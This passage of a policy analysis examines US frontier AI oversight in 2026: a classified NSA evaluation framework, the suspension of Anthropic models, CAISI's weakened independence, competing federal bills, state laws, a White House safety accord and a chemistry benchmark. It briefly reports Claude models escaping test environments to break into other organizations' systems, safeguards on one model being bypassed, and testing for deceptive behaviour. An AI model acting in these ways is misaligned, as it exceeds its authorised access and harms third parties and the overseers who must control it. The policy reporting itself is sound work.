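The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. A White House official told Axios in August that this did not mean the government would "broadcast" the framework to everyone. CBS News (2026) found it still unpublished on 10 September. By then the nonprofit Protect Democracy had filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the text, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis, and had sued four agencies to get a response. In its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), Protect Democracy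 argues that the framework appears to be unclassified because officials have acknowledged it and shown it to private companies.

The lawsuit has produced little so far. The government handed over 132 pages in mid-September, and the AI critic Gary Marcus described the framework as "very partly" revealed. His *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) reproduces the first page. The Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to produce key documents, despite a September agreement between the two sides. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported the refusal on 2 November, three months after officials had finished the framework.

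### How voluntary the review is

In June, ten days after Trump signed the order and before the framework existed, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply with a directive that led the company to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide, according to Protect Democracy. Mythos 5 became available again first to a group of partners whose names have not been published.

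Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent the shutdown working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). A developer could not test for such alignment in advance. Lutnick also reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic did not keep its commitments. Anthropic had by then promised the government early access to its most capable models, so early access looks more like a condition of staying on the market than a favour, at least for this company.

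In the same month, OpenAI limited its forthcoming models to government-vetted partners at the government's request, which delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6. Protect Democracy points out that there was no public order. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a test result prompted the request, or how freely OpenAI agreed to it two weeks after the directive to Anthropic.

A developer that wants to know whether to submit a model has to compare the cost of the review with the cost of a possible shutdown. Let *d* be the cost of the delay, *L* the cost of a shutdown, *p*₀ the chance of a shutdown if the developer declines the review, and *p*₁ the chance if it takes part. Considering only these costs, it should take part when

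*d* < (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L*

Suppose the review delays a launch by ten days, and a shutdown lasts eighteen, as Fable 5's did. Suppose each day of shutdown harms the developer three times as much as a day of delay, because customers have come to depend on the model. Then *d* is 10 and *L* is 54, and the developer should take part in the review if that cuts the chance of a shutdown by more than about 19 percentage points.

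The numbers are only illustrative, but the formula shows that fear of a shutdown is not enough to make a developer cooperate; cooperation must also make a shutdown less likely. Fable 5 gives developers reason to doubt that it does, because the government helped test the model before launch and still ordered its suspension. An anonymous legal expert similarly asked in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* why a developer would collaborate if it believed that the government acted drastically on inaccurate tests. The large developers still accepted the framework two months later, perhaps because they judged that refusing would be worse, or because they also want government business.

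The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how much that business can matter. Defense officials wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic wanted to rule out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. After talks failed, the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that military contractors would have to stop using Claude, as Reader Supported News' *Judge Blocks Pentagon Order Branding Anthropic a National Security Risk* recounts. Firms with links to hostile foreign governments have received the same label.

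The courts have split over the designation. In March 2026 Judge Rita Lin, in California, halted it and found that the government had violated the First Amendment in an act of political retribution, according to Raw Story's *Trump's bid to blacklist Anthropic as national security threat* (2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

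Anthropic had not failed a test, and there is no public evidence that anyone has threatened a developer with this label for refusing a review. The case is still relevant because the government imposed a heavy commercial cost on a developer over a disagreement about terms. The reasoning the court accepted could also apply to any other developer, since every developer can influence its own models. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) asks whether officials might use the early-access review to impose "soft mandates" or win concessions. A company that has watched both episodes would feel that pressure even if no official made an explicit threat.

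This kind of pressure works on American companies that sell closed models. It has little effect on Chinese developers, and Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen, two advanced open models (Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026)). The framework also doesn't cover American open-weight models. A US developer that intends to publish its weights can skip a review it would face if it kept them on its own servers, even though publishing weights is the only kind of release that can't be undone. Few companies would give up the income from a closed model to avoid a month's delay, but the review will miss any problems in models from developers that already prefer open release.

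### The NSA as author and judge

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organization, objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this concentrates authority without outside validation. If the benchmark is badly designed, no expert outside the process can notice.

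The benchmark could lead the NSA to cover too few models or too many, and the agency itself would be judging whether its test was sound. Suppose the benchmark gives each model five attempts at a task, and a model that succeeds on average once in fifty attempts fails all five. Someone with a large budget could run hundreds of attempts and gain access, but the NSA might leave the model uncovered because its test was too short. A test with unrealistically easy targets would instead cover models that pose little danger.

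FAS proposes that the Defense Department designate federally funded research and development centres as outside assessors. These centres, such as MITRE's national security centre, MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, do long-term technical work for the government under special contracts. They already have secure buildings and specialist staff, and unlike many private evaluators, they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Government officials with security clearances would still make the final decision. FAS compares this arrangement to FedRAMP, the programme through which the government authorizes cloud services for federal use.

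An assessor would add time and expense, but FAS thinks the cost is manageable because the centres already work under defence contracts. Their independence is a harder problem. They would have no stake in a developer's success, but the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, funds much of their work. They could probably tell the NSA that its scoring method was wrong, but would find it harder to say that the agency had inflated a risk to keep a model for itself. The proposal is therefore better at catching technical errors than at restraining the government, although technical errors are likely to be the more common problem with a benchmark this new.

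FAS also wants NIST to consult the NSA and CISA and then publish criteria for trusted partners, based on the functions an organization performs. This would be easy to do and hard to oppose on security grounds. A regional power company could then find out whether it qualifies for early access to a model that might protect its network, and a rejected applicant would have some basis for complaint. At present, officials could favour a friendly company over a more vulnerable one without outsiders being able to tell.

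### Which parts need to be secret

There is a good case for keeping part of a hacking test secret. The most realistic test of whether a model can break into well-defended systems uses unfixed flaws, and publishing those would help attackers exploit them. A published threshold might reveal to foreign governments what the NSA considers dangerous, and developers could train models on published questions. The government also has to protect the models it borrows. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive model details and cyber-threat data in federal systems could attract malicious actors, which is a reason not to disclose where the models are or how officials guard them.

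All of this supports keeping the questions, the threshold and the storage arrangements secret, but it does much less to justify hiding the definition of a covered model, the offices that take part in the review or how a developer can dispute a result. Fortune (2026) reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called withholding the framework "baffling" and argued that secret, voluntary rules cannot regulate the world's most important technology. Agencies regularly revise published guidance, and the companies this framework applies to already know its contents, which weakens the argument officials might make that an unpublished document is easier to revise while they learn what works.

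Taylor would publish the tests themselves. His argument is strongest on catching errors. After the June directive, for instance, outside researchers could have run a published test on a dozen models within days and reported whether Fable 5 was unusual or whether, as Anthropic found, much weaker models could do the same.

The government should not be expected to publish all of a test built on unpatched vulnerabilities, but it could publish the kinds of task, the number of attempts, the tools it gives the model and the burden of proof. It could also release old questions once software makers have fixed the flaws those questions rely on. Researchers could then check whether the method gives sensible results without seeing the current questions. NIST, which launched an evaluation platform in July 2026, would be a natural host for the public part and would give outsiders more open access to American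 testing than the NSA can.

Secrecy also affects competition. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition from the left and right wants the White House to publish the framework, and that open-source developers were largely absent from the preview. Large developers commented on the draft and can ask officials what an unclear term means, while a smaller company has to guess. The direct harm is probably modest for now, because the framework leaves out open models and seems likely to leave out less advanced ones. It will grow if a small company builds a closed model near the frontier and has to plan a launch around rules it has not read.

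The effect abroad may matter more for who sets the standard. In the previous section's coordination game, a state gains when others adopt its test, but they cannot adopt a test they cannot read. The law firm Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the classified American benchmark with the EU's publicly available criteria. A regulator in Canada or Japan can already copy the EU's criteria, but it can only trust the American benchmark's result, if the US government shares it.

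When the White House finished the framework, it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner. The EU declined to comment and the UK did not respond, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, argues that the US government's early access to new models and the June directive are both part of a broader shift, in which decisions about who may use frontier models are quietly moving out of open political debate. In practice, the United States can decide what happens to American models worldwide while giving other countries very little they could use as a standard of their own.

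### CAISSI's diminished independence

A public American standard would need a public body to maintain it. CAISI is the obvious candidate, but it is poorly equipped for the job. In November the Associated Press found that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News. Members of Congress had been asking since August why its reports on how safely AI systems performed had suddenly stopped. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. OpenAI, whose models it tests, had asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support.

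Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Their account is consistent with an earlier report. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, says that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs its science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Lutnick had invited both men to co-manage the centre about six months earlier.

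Both men also have a role under Executive Order 14409, which requires the NSA's director to consult the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser before designating a model. If they now also direct CAISSI's senior staff, the centre can hardly serve as a separate check on the classified process. Its staff may still do good technical work and catch errors that the NSA misses, but its officials would have to take any disagreement with a designation to people who had helped make it.

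Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute CAISSI's findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Those benefits are plausible, given how little it has now. They would do more for the quality of its tests than for public confidence in them, since outsiders would still have to take its conclusions on trust if it published nothing.

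The Associated Press contrasts this with car safety, where a federal agency crashes vehicles into walls, shares the data with the public and sets national standards. Buyers and rival manufacturers can look at the results, and foreign regulators can compare them with their own. CAISI's published reports had given outsiders limited access to similar results for AI models.

The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISSI. It said in a statement that Trump had established a Super Intelligence Force, had commissioned a report on risks from his council of science advisers, and would ensure continued US leadership. It did not explain why the centre had stopped issuing public reports or say when it would resume.

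## Proposed federal laws and state laws in the United States

CAISI could stop publishing its test results without breaking any law. Congress could require publication by law, and a new president could not cancel that requirement on the first day in office the way Trump canceled Biden's executive order. Members of Congress have written several bills on frontier AI since the summer of 2026. California already enforces its own law, and New York's takes effect in January 2027.

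### What a statute adds

A developer that refuses a review under Executive Order 14409 pays no fine. Officials can only pressure it by other means, such as the export controls they used against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Congress could set in advance the penalty for refusing, the conditions for stopping a release, and how the developer can appeal.

A statute can also make officials write their tests in public. When Congress tells an agency to issue a binding rule, the agency normally has to publish a draft, invite public comment and explain its final choices. A company can then ask a court to strike the rule down if the agency ignored important evidence. The 2018 export-control act, the likely basis of the June directive, exempts officials from these steps. Five Democratic senators complained in August that the administration's oversight was unpredictable and its standards opaque, according to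 the Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand's *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). Congress would have to address secrecy explicitly, though, because the ordinary rules on public comment make an exception for military matters, and an agency might otherwise publish the paperwork but keep the hacking test classified.

Congress also controls funding. In its critique of OpenAI's policy proposal, the Institute for Security and Technology pointed out that a requirement to pass a CAISI assessment is effective only to the extent that the centre has the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. On its current budget of $10 million, the centre could do little of this.

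### Three federal bills

Three serious frontier AI bills were under consideration in early December 2026. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced models, and would allow the government to block dangerous ones. The bills differ on who tests the models and how much depends on the results.

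| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Reps. Don Beyer (D), Sara Jacobs (D) and Celeste Maloy (R) | Sen. Adam Schiff (D) | Rep. Lori Trahan (D) |
| Status | Discussion draft, released 2 December | Schiff announced its introduction on 3 December | Trahan released a summary on 19 November |
| Who writes the standard | The government, and it is binding | The new regulator sets up the evaluations | The new regulator sets up the evaluations, with no binding federal safety standards |
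| Who runs the test | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations |
| Approval before release | No licence, but models must meet the standards | Required | No licence |
| Who can block a release | The Commerce Secretary | The government, including by withholding approval | The government |

SAFE would change the most, because its evaluators would test a model before the developer's own staff could use it, as well as before public release. The current federal review comes shortly before release, too late to catch a problem like the Hugging Face break-in, where the damage happened during a test. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Rep. Sara Jacobs also promises civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and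 immediate danger. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which would give them a reason to look for dangers the official test misses.

SAFE is also the first bill to deal directly with the speed of AI development. The Commerce Department's testing centre could require a developer to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow, or the inputs used to build those models, and to maintain a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the centre ban fully automated AI research. Developers don't agree on how to measure capabilities, however, so whoever chose the measure would largely decide how much progress a limit on capability growth allowed.

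MONITOR would create a licensing system. Hashim and colleagues see this as a formal version of what the Trump administration already does, and the release of GPT-5.6 supports their view. OpenAI limited the model's launch at the government's request, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given the company the "green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, considers this de facto government approval of a release. Under a statutory licensing system, a developer would at least know what it had to show.

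Licensing also changes what happens when testers fall behind. Suppose developers finish thirty frontier models in a year, and two teams test them, taking four weeks per model. Each team can test thirteen models a year, so four go untested. A licensing requirement would keep those four off the market, while a rule that lets developers release a model unless officials object would allow all four out. Licensing is safer in this case, but developers would soon complain to Congress about delays caused by a shortage of testers rather than by safety concerns.

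FRONTIER is the mildest of the three and has the longest history. It began as part of the Great American AI Act, a draft of more than 250 pages that Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte released in June. Seven weeks later they introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, H.R. 9925. The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* calls that fast for Congress. That version set requirements by the size of the developer, including risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill, though Trahan says they are still talking.

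Without binding federal safety standards, a verification organization under FRONTIER could report that a model is dangerous, but the law would not define what level of danger is unacceptable. That threshold would come from the developer, the verifier or an official deciding whether to use the blocking power. Supporters regard this flexibility as a strength. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, argues in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that perfect but fixed rules won't work because the technology moves too fast, and that a competitive market of accountable verifiers will.

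The Institute for Security and Technology makes a good case for using a government team instead. There are only about five frontier labs, so a government team could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch. The government also already has the classified knowledge required to test hacking ability realistically. Private verifiers seem better suited to checking whether a company follows its own procedures, which takes less secret information and more time on site.

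SAFE's weak point is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other duties would start eighteen months after enactment. If the bill became law on 1 July 2027, they would begin on 1 January 2029, nineteen days before the next president takes office. Officials need time to write standards and hire evaluators, and bills that rely on outside verifiers would have to allow time for them to form. But the executive branch can move much faster. The White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Congress could reduce the delay by having a few simple duties, such as access for government testers, start immediately.

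On a normal schedule, none of the three bills can pass in its present form before the current Congress ends on 3 January, when unfinished bills expire. Their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the new Congress, which Democrats will control. A bill will still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers. SAFE, the only bipartisan bill, has one Republican sponsor.

Anthropic has circulated a narrower draft, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes the leaked text. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Registered evaluators, whom the labs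 could pay, would have to report such a risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing an assessment.

An Anthropic spokesperson called these "sensible policies", and the company has good reason to want written limits on that power, since it once had ninety minutes to obey an unexplained directive. But "imminent" is a strict standard, and a model that would let a patient attacker build a weapon over the next year might not meet it. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. That seems right if the new limits replaced the government's existing powers. If those powers remained, officials could go back to export controls, and Anthropic would gain little protection.

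### What California and New York require

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. When a developer releases a model above the 10²⁶ threshold, it must publish a report that covers matters such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must also publish their risk framework, summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose how far they involved outside evaluators. They send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

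Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to that office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The Act protects employees who report serious dangers, and a large developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

New York came closer to setting a safety test for models. The first version of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025, barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill did not define a passing score, but a court might have had to decide whether a particular model was safe enough. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that removed the ban and brought the text close to California's SB 53.

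New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The Act creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

Like SB 53, the amended RAISE Act holds developers to their own published rules and contains no test or pass mark. For example, if a company's framework commits it to measuring how much a model helps novices with biology before every release, California's Attorney General can take it to court for skipping the measurement. But the company has probably complied if it runs the measurement, finds a large effect and releases the model because its framework tolerates large effects. Publication does let outsiders criticize a lenient framework, and the penalties make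 it riskier to quietly abandon a promise when a rival is about to launch. CSIS sees an emerging consensus on having developers implement and publish safety frameworks.

### The dispute over preemption

A valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can also bar states from legislating on a subject. Lawyers call both preemption. Congress can let states set stricter requirements than the federal standard (a floor) or forbid them to do so (a ceiling).

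In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump then tried to limit state laws without Congress. His executive order of 11 December 2025 told the Justice Department to form a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list laws it considered too burdensome. The order also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with such laws and called for legislation setting a single national framework.

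An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so this one relied on lawsuits and funding. The Justice Department set up its task force in January 2026, but states have continued to legislate. California lawmakers opened their new session in December 2026 with bills on independent oversight of frontier developers and on AI that improves itself (Newsweek, *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules*, 2026). By then, the administration's priorities had shifted. According to Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), officials had mostly dealt with AI safety by trying to preempt state laws, and this changed when Mythos was announced in April.

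Congress took up preemption again in June. The Great American AI Act would have suspended for three years state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (Washington Examiner, 2026) describes opposition to the draft from industry, labour and civil society groups. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on another draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. Anthropic's draft would also preempt some state laws, but none of the three bills from November and December preempts stronger state laws.

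One argument for a single national rule is that a developer trains one model for the whole country. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat who sponsored the July version of FRONTIER, said in a statement from Representative Jay Obernolte's office that he wanted to avoid a "fifty-state patchwork". If ten states each required their own biology test, the tests would cost developers a lot and might not make anyone safer. A democratic objection to state rules is that California's, if it is the strictest, may in practice govern a model used in Ohio, whose voters don't elect California's legislators. States also lack the federal government's intelligence about foreign hackers and weapons programmes.

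Opponents answer that Congress might replace working protections with weaker ones. In a September letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other advocacy groups asked the Senate for binding, government-written standards that states could add to. Bullock considered the Great American AI Act the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption made it worse than no law. A bill that combined that draft's three-year preemption, starting immediately, with SAFE's eighteen-month delay would also leave developers under neither the state nor the federal rules for half the preemption period.

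Opponents of preemption currently have the stronger argument, because the state laws differ little in practice. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act require similar documents, and a company can meet both laws' reporting deadlines by following the shorter one. The argument for preemption will become much stronger if states move from requiring disclosure to requiring tests, because a company may have to run separate experiments for each state's test, whereas it can reuse a disclosure document. Congress could then set one national test for a given danger and preempt only competing state tests for that danger, leaving state rules on disclosure, whistleblowers and liability in place.

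Republican votes may still depend on preemption. Obernolte sponsored the July bill, which was meant to set uniform national standards, and other Republicans supported it, while the December bills together have only one Republican supporter. The sponsors of the December bills may have to accept some limits on state power to get a federal test.

### Whether one state can set a national standard

A state disclosure law easily affects the whole country. When Anthropic or OpenAI publishes a framework to comply with California law, a regulator in Texas or Japan can read it for free. The company has no reason to write a separate framework for other places, and a false statement in the published one could cost it money in a California court.

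A state test would spread to other jurisdictions less reliably than a federal one. California can regulate what developers do inside the state, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there. It could therefore try to require tests of models that a company uses only internally, much as a national government can with developers on its territory. New York has fewer laboratories, so its influence over developers depends more on their wish to sell there. A developer that disliked a New York test could withhold a model from the state, but it would lose a lot of business with banks and law firms. A developer that left California would have to move thousands of staff who are hard to replace, and it would still have to follow the state's rules for models it sold there.

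The Constitution leaves states some room to set verification standards for AI models. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, even though farmers in other states raise nearly all the pork that Californians eat. A state can therefore set conditions for its own market that change how companies operate elsewhere. But courts can strike down a law that discriminates against other states' businesses, and compelled disclosure raises free-speech problems. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they moderate hate speech and other disputed content. A report on a model's biology tests is more factual, so a rule requiring one has a better chance of surviving, but a rule that made developers give opinions on contested risks could be vulnerable.

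California's clearest influence has been through definitions that others copy. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk partly as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. New York's amended law follows the Californian model closely, and Anthropic's federal draft uses the same figures. SB 53 uses these figures to identify the dangers a developer must plan for, while Anthropic's draft uses them to limit when the government may intervene.

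## Company standards, outside auditors and self-regulation

California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow safety frameworks they write themselves. This is one form of private authority, in which companies, or groups they fund, write a standard and a government adopts, tolerates or relies on it. California adopts these frameworks by giving them legal force. A government tolerates private standards when it lets them take the place of a law, and relies on them when its officials use a privately written test to reach their own conclusions. In autumn 2026, the US federal government accepted voluntary safety promises from six companies and gained a chemistry test written by a private firm.

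Most of the leading developers outside China are American, so a standard they agree on among themselves could spread to many countries before any foreign government comments on it.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX (which now owns Elon Musk's xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary agreement. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, pitched the idea at a state dinner for Xi Jinping and then wrote the draft. Microsoft and Amazon, which both train their own models and sell other developers' models through their cloud services, attended the event but did not sign. Amazon's researchers had found the way round Fable 5's safeguards that led to the June shutdown, so the accord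 lacks a company that has shown it is good at finding such problems.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each company should establish:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking into systems in ways the company did not intend.
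2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees all this and receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor.

The wording on hacking followed a series of incidents during testing. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organizations' systems without authorization. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents. Because the accord covers training as well as deployment, it could catch problems that the federal review under Executive Order 14409 would come too late to prevent.

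The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies understood that they had to police themselves (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The text leaves open the possibility that the four steps will later become law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on the day he signed it that the mechanism for addressing AI's risks was "still under discussion". A company could still face a lawsuit for falsely telling customers or investors that it was complying, but probably not for openly abandoning the accord.

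### Auditors before standards

On 4 October Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to follow up on the accord. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and a former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. Trump said the task force would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies (Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026)).

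The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle the technology. That period ends in mid-February 2027. Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026) reports that Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, run the working group on the accord. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is building a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The leaders told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but did not discuss new laws or rules at their first official meeting.

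The accord had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists those the six companies agreed to on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, announce a roadmap for its technical safety controls and hire an external auditor, which has no deadline for finishing its work. By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

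The deadline for hiring auditors falls a month before the deadline for having standards to audit against. This may just reflect a wish to show quick progress, and an auditor hired early can point out gaps in a draft. But each company writes its own internal standards, which its auditor will then apply.

Suppose one company's standard requires a biology test before every release and forbids releasing any model that raises novices' success rate by more than ten percentage points. A second company's standard requires the same test once a year and doesn't specify what to do with the result. An auditor could truthfully report that the controls at both companies are working as intended. A reader of the two reports might conclude that the companies were equally careful.

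The four layers closely resemble how a large company checks its accounts, with internal controls, an internal audit team, an outside auditor and a board committee. In accounting, however, a separate board writes the rules, and a company cannot choose its own definition of profit. After the Enron scandal, Congress also created a public oversight board to inspect the auditors. The accord has no equivalent of either board. Its closest substitute is a promise that the companies will "meet regularly to establish standards and best practices", which the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* calls an overlooked concession by Trump. The December commitments include no common standard, but the companies could still agree on one at those meetings.

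### Who checks the developers

The companies already work on shared methods through the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Its members fund it and have agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. Its technical reports explain how to run tests, such as those comparing how novices perform with and without a model. Shared methods are valuable because developers who run the same biology test in different ways cannot compare their results. But the Forum cannot make a member run a test, and it does not decide which models are too dangerous to release.

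Its methods can still gain some legal weight in California through the frameworks that SB 53 requires. Microsoft and Amazon would then have helped write those methods even though they stayed out of the accord.

The accord lets companies hire an "auditor or evaluator". An evaluator tests what a model can do, while an auditor checks whether the company followed its own procedures, which mainly requires access to records and staff. A company could therefore satisfy the accord by hiring an accounting firm that never tests a model, or a technical group that never looks at how managers used its results.

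Developers decide how much either kind of evaluator can see. The Council on Foreign Relations article *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, whose authors include former senior AI officials from the NSA and NIST, explains that companies currently grant access at their own discretion, under non-disclosure agreements and one release at a time. An evaluator whose findings embarrass a developer therefore has no guarantee of access to its next model.

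METR declines payment from developers for its evaluations, which reduces one source of pressure, although it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. It still needs a developer's permission for internal access, and Anthropic's redactions in METR's October study show how much of the evidence a developer can keep from readers. The external auditors under the accord will probably depend on developers for money as well as access, since each company hires its own.

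Developers sometimes publish unwelcome findings. In May 2025 Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, advised Anthropic against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic released a later version after more training and reported the advice in the accompanying document. This supports voluntary testing, because the evaluator found a problem early enough for the developer to act, and the public learned about it. But Anthropic was free to ignore the advice and to keep it out of the document. A standard would have to require publication to get the same result from a less forthcoming company.

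### A private firm's test for the government

Governments also depend on companies to write tests. On 28 October 2026, Scale AI, a company that builds training data and tests for AI, released DualChem, the first benchmark from its partnership with CAISSI. The two had announced the partnership in February 2025, under an agreement that lets a federal laboratory and a company do research together. Scale asked which area of national security to start with, and the government chose chemistry.

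DualChem measures how models handle chemistry questions that could serve a good or a bad purpose. Earlier chemistry tests mostly used openly harmful requests, which a model can learn to refuse without understanding much about the danger. A DualChem question might ask how to synthesize a protein, a process that could produce something useful or harmful. The benchmark has 600 questions on subjects including molecular design and synthesis procedures. Experts selected the questions, and evaluators with PhD-level knowledge reviewed them.

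Scale tested about 30 frontier models. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that they generally answered about 50% of the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. The models' assessments of how dangerous a question was often differed from the experts'. Models usually answered even when they identified that a question might be dual-use. Scale's researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such relationship.

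The finding about refusals is more useful than the accuracy scores. It suggests that developers have not taught their models to weigh risk against benefit in chemistry, which they can work on directly. The accuracy scores are reasonably precise, since with 600 questions the 95% confidence interval around 67% runs from about 63% to 71%. But they measure how much chemistry a model gets right, while the government mainly wants to know how much a novice gains from using it. A model that scores 67% on questions whose answers are all in a textbook could give a patient novice little extra help, while one that scores 50% could explain the few steps that usually defeat beginners. To measure the gain, testers would need to compare people working with and without the model.

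Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, said that the government has to analyse the results and make the policy decisions. That leaves the government to set the pass mark. Scale still has considerable influence, because its choice of questions affects which models look dangerous. It has kept the questions private so that developers cannot train on them. This is a sensible precaution, but it also prevents other chemists from checking whether the questions are good.

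Scale also has ties to the companies it tests. It has sold training data to several developers, and in June 2025, four months after Scale announced the partnership, Meta bought a 49% non-voting stake in the company. There is no sign that these ties affected DualChem. CAISSI could guard against such influence by having its own chemists review a random sample of the questions and by running the test itself on the models that matter most. Fenkell said that Scale could easily repeat the process in any area the government cares about. CAISSI has little money and may well have Scale do so, so it would be worth settling these precautions before the next benchmark.

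### What FINRA has and an AI body would lack

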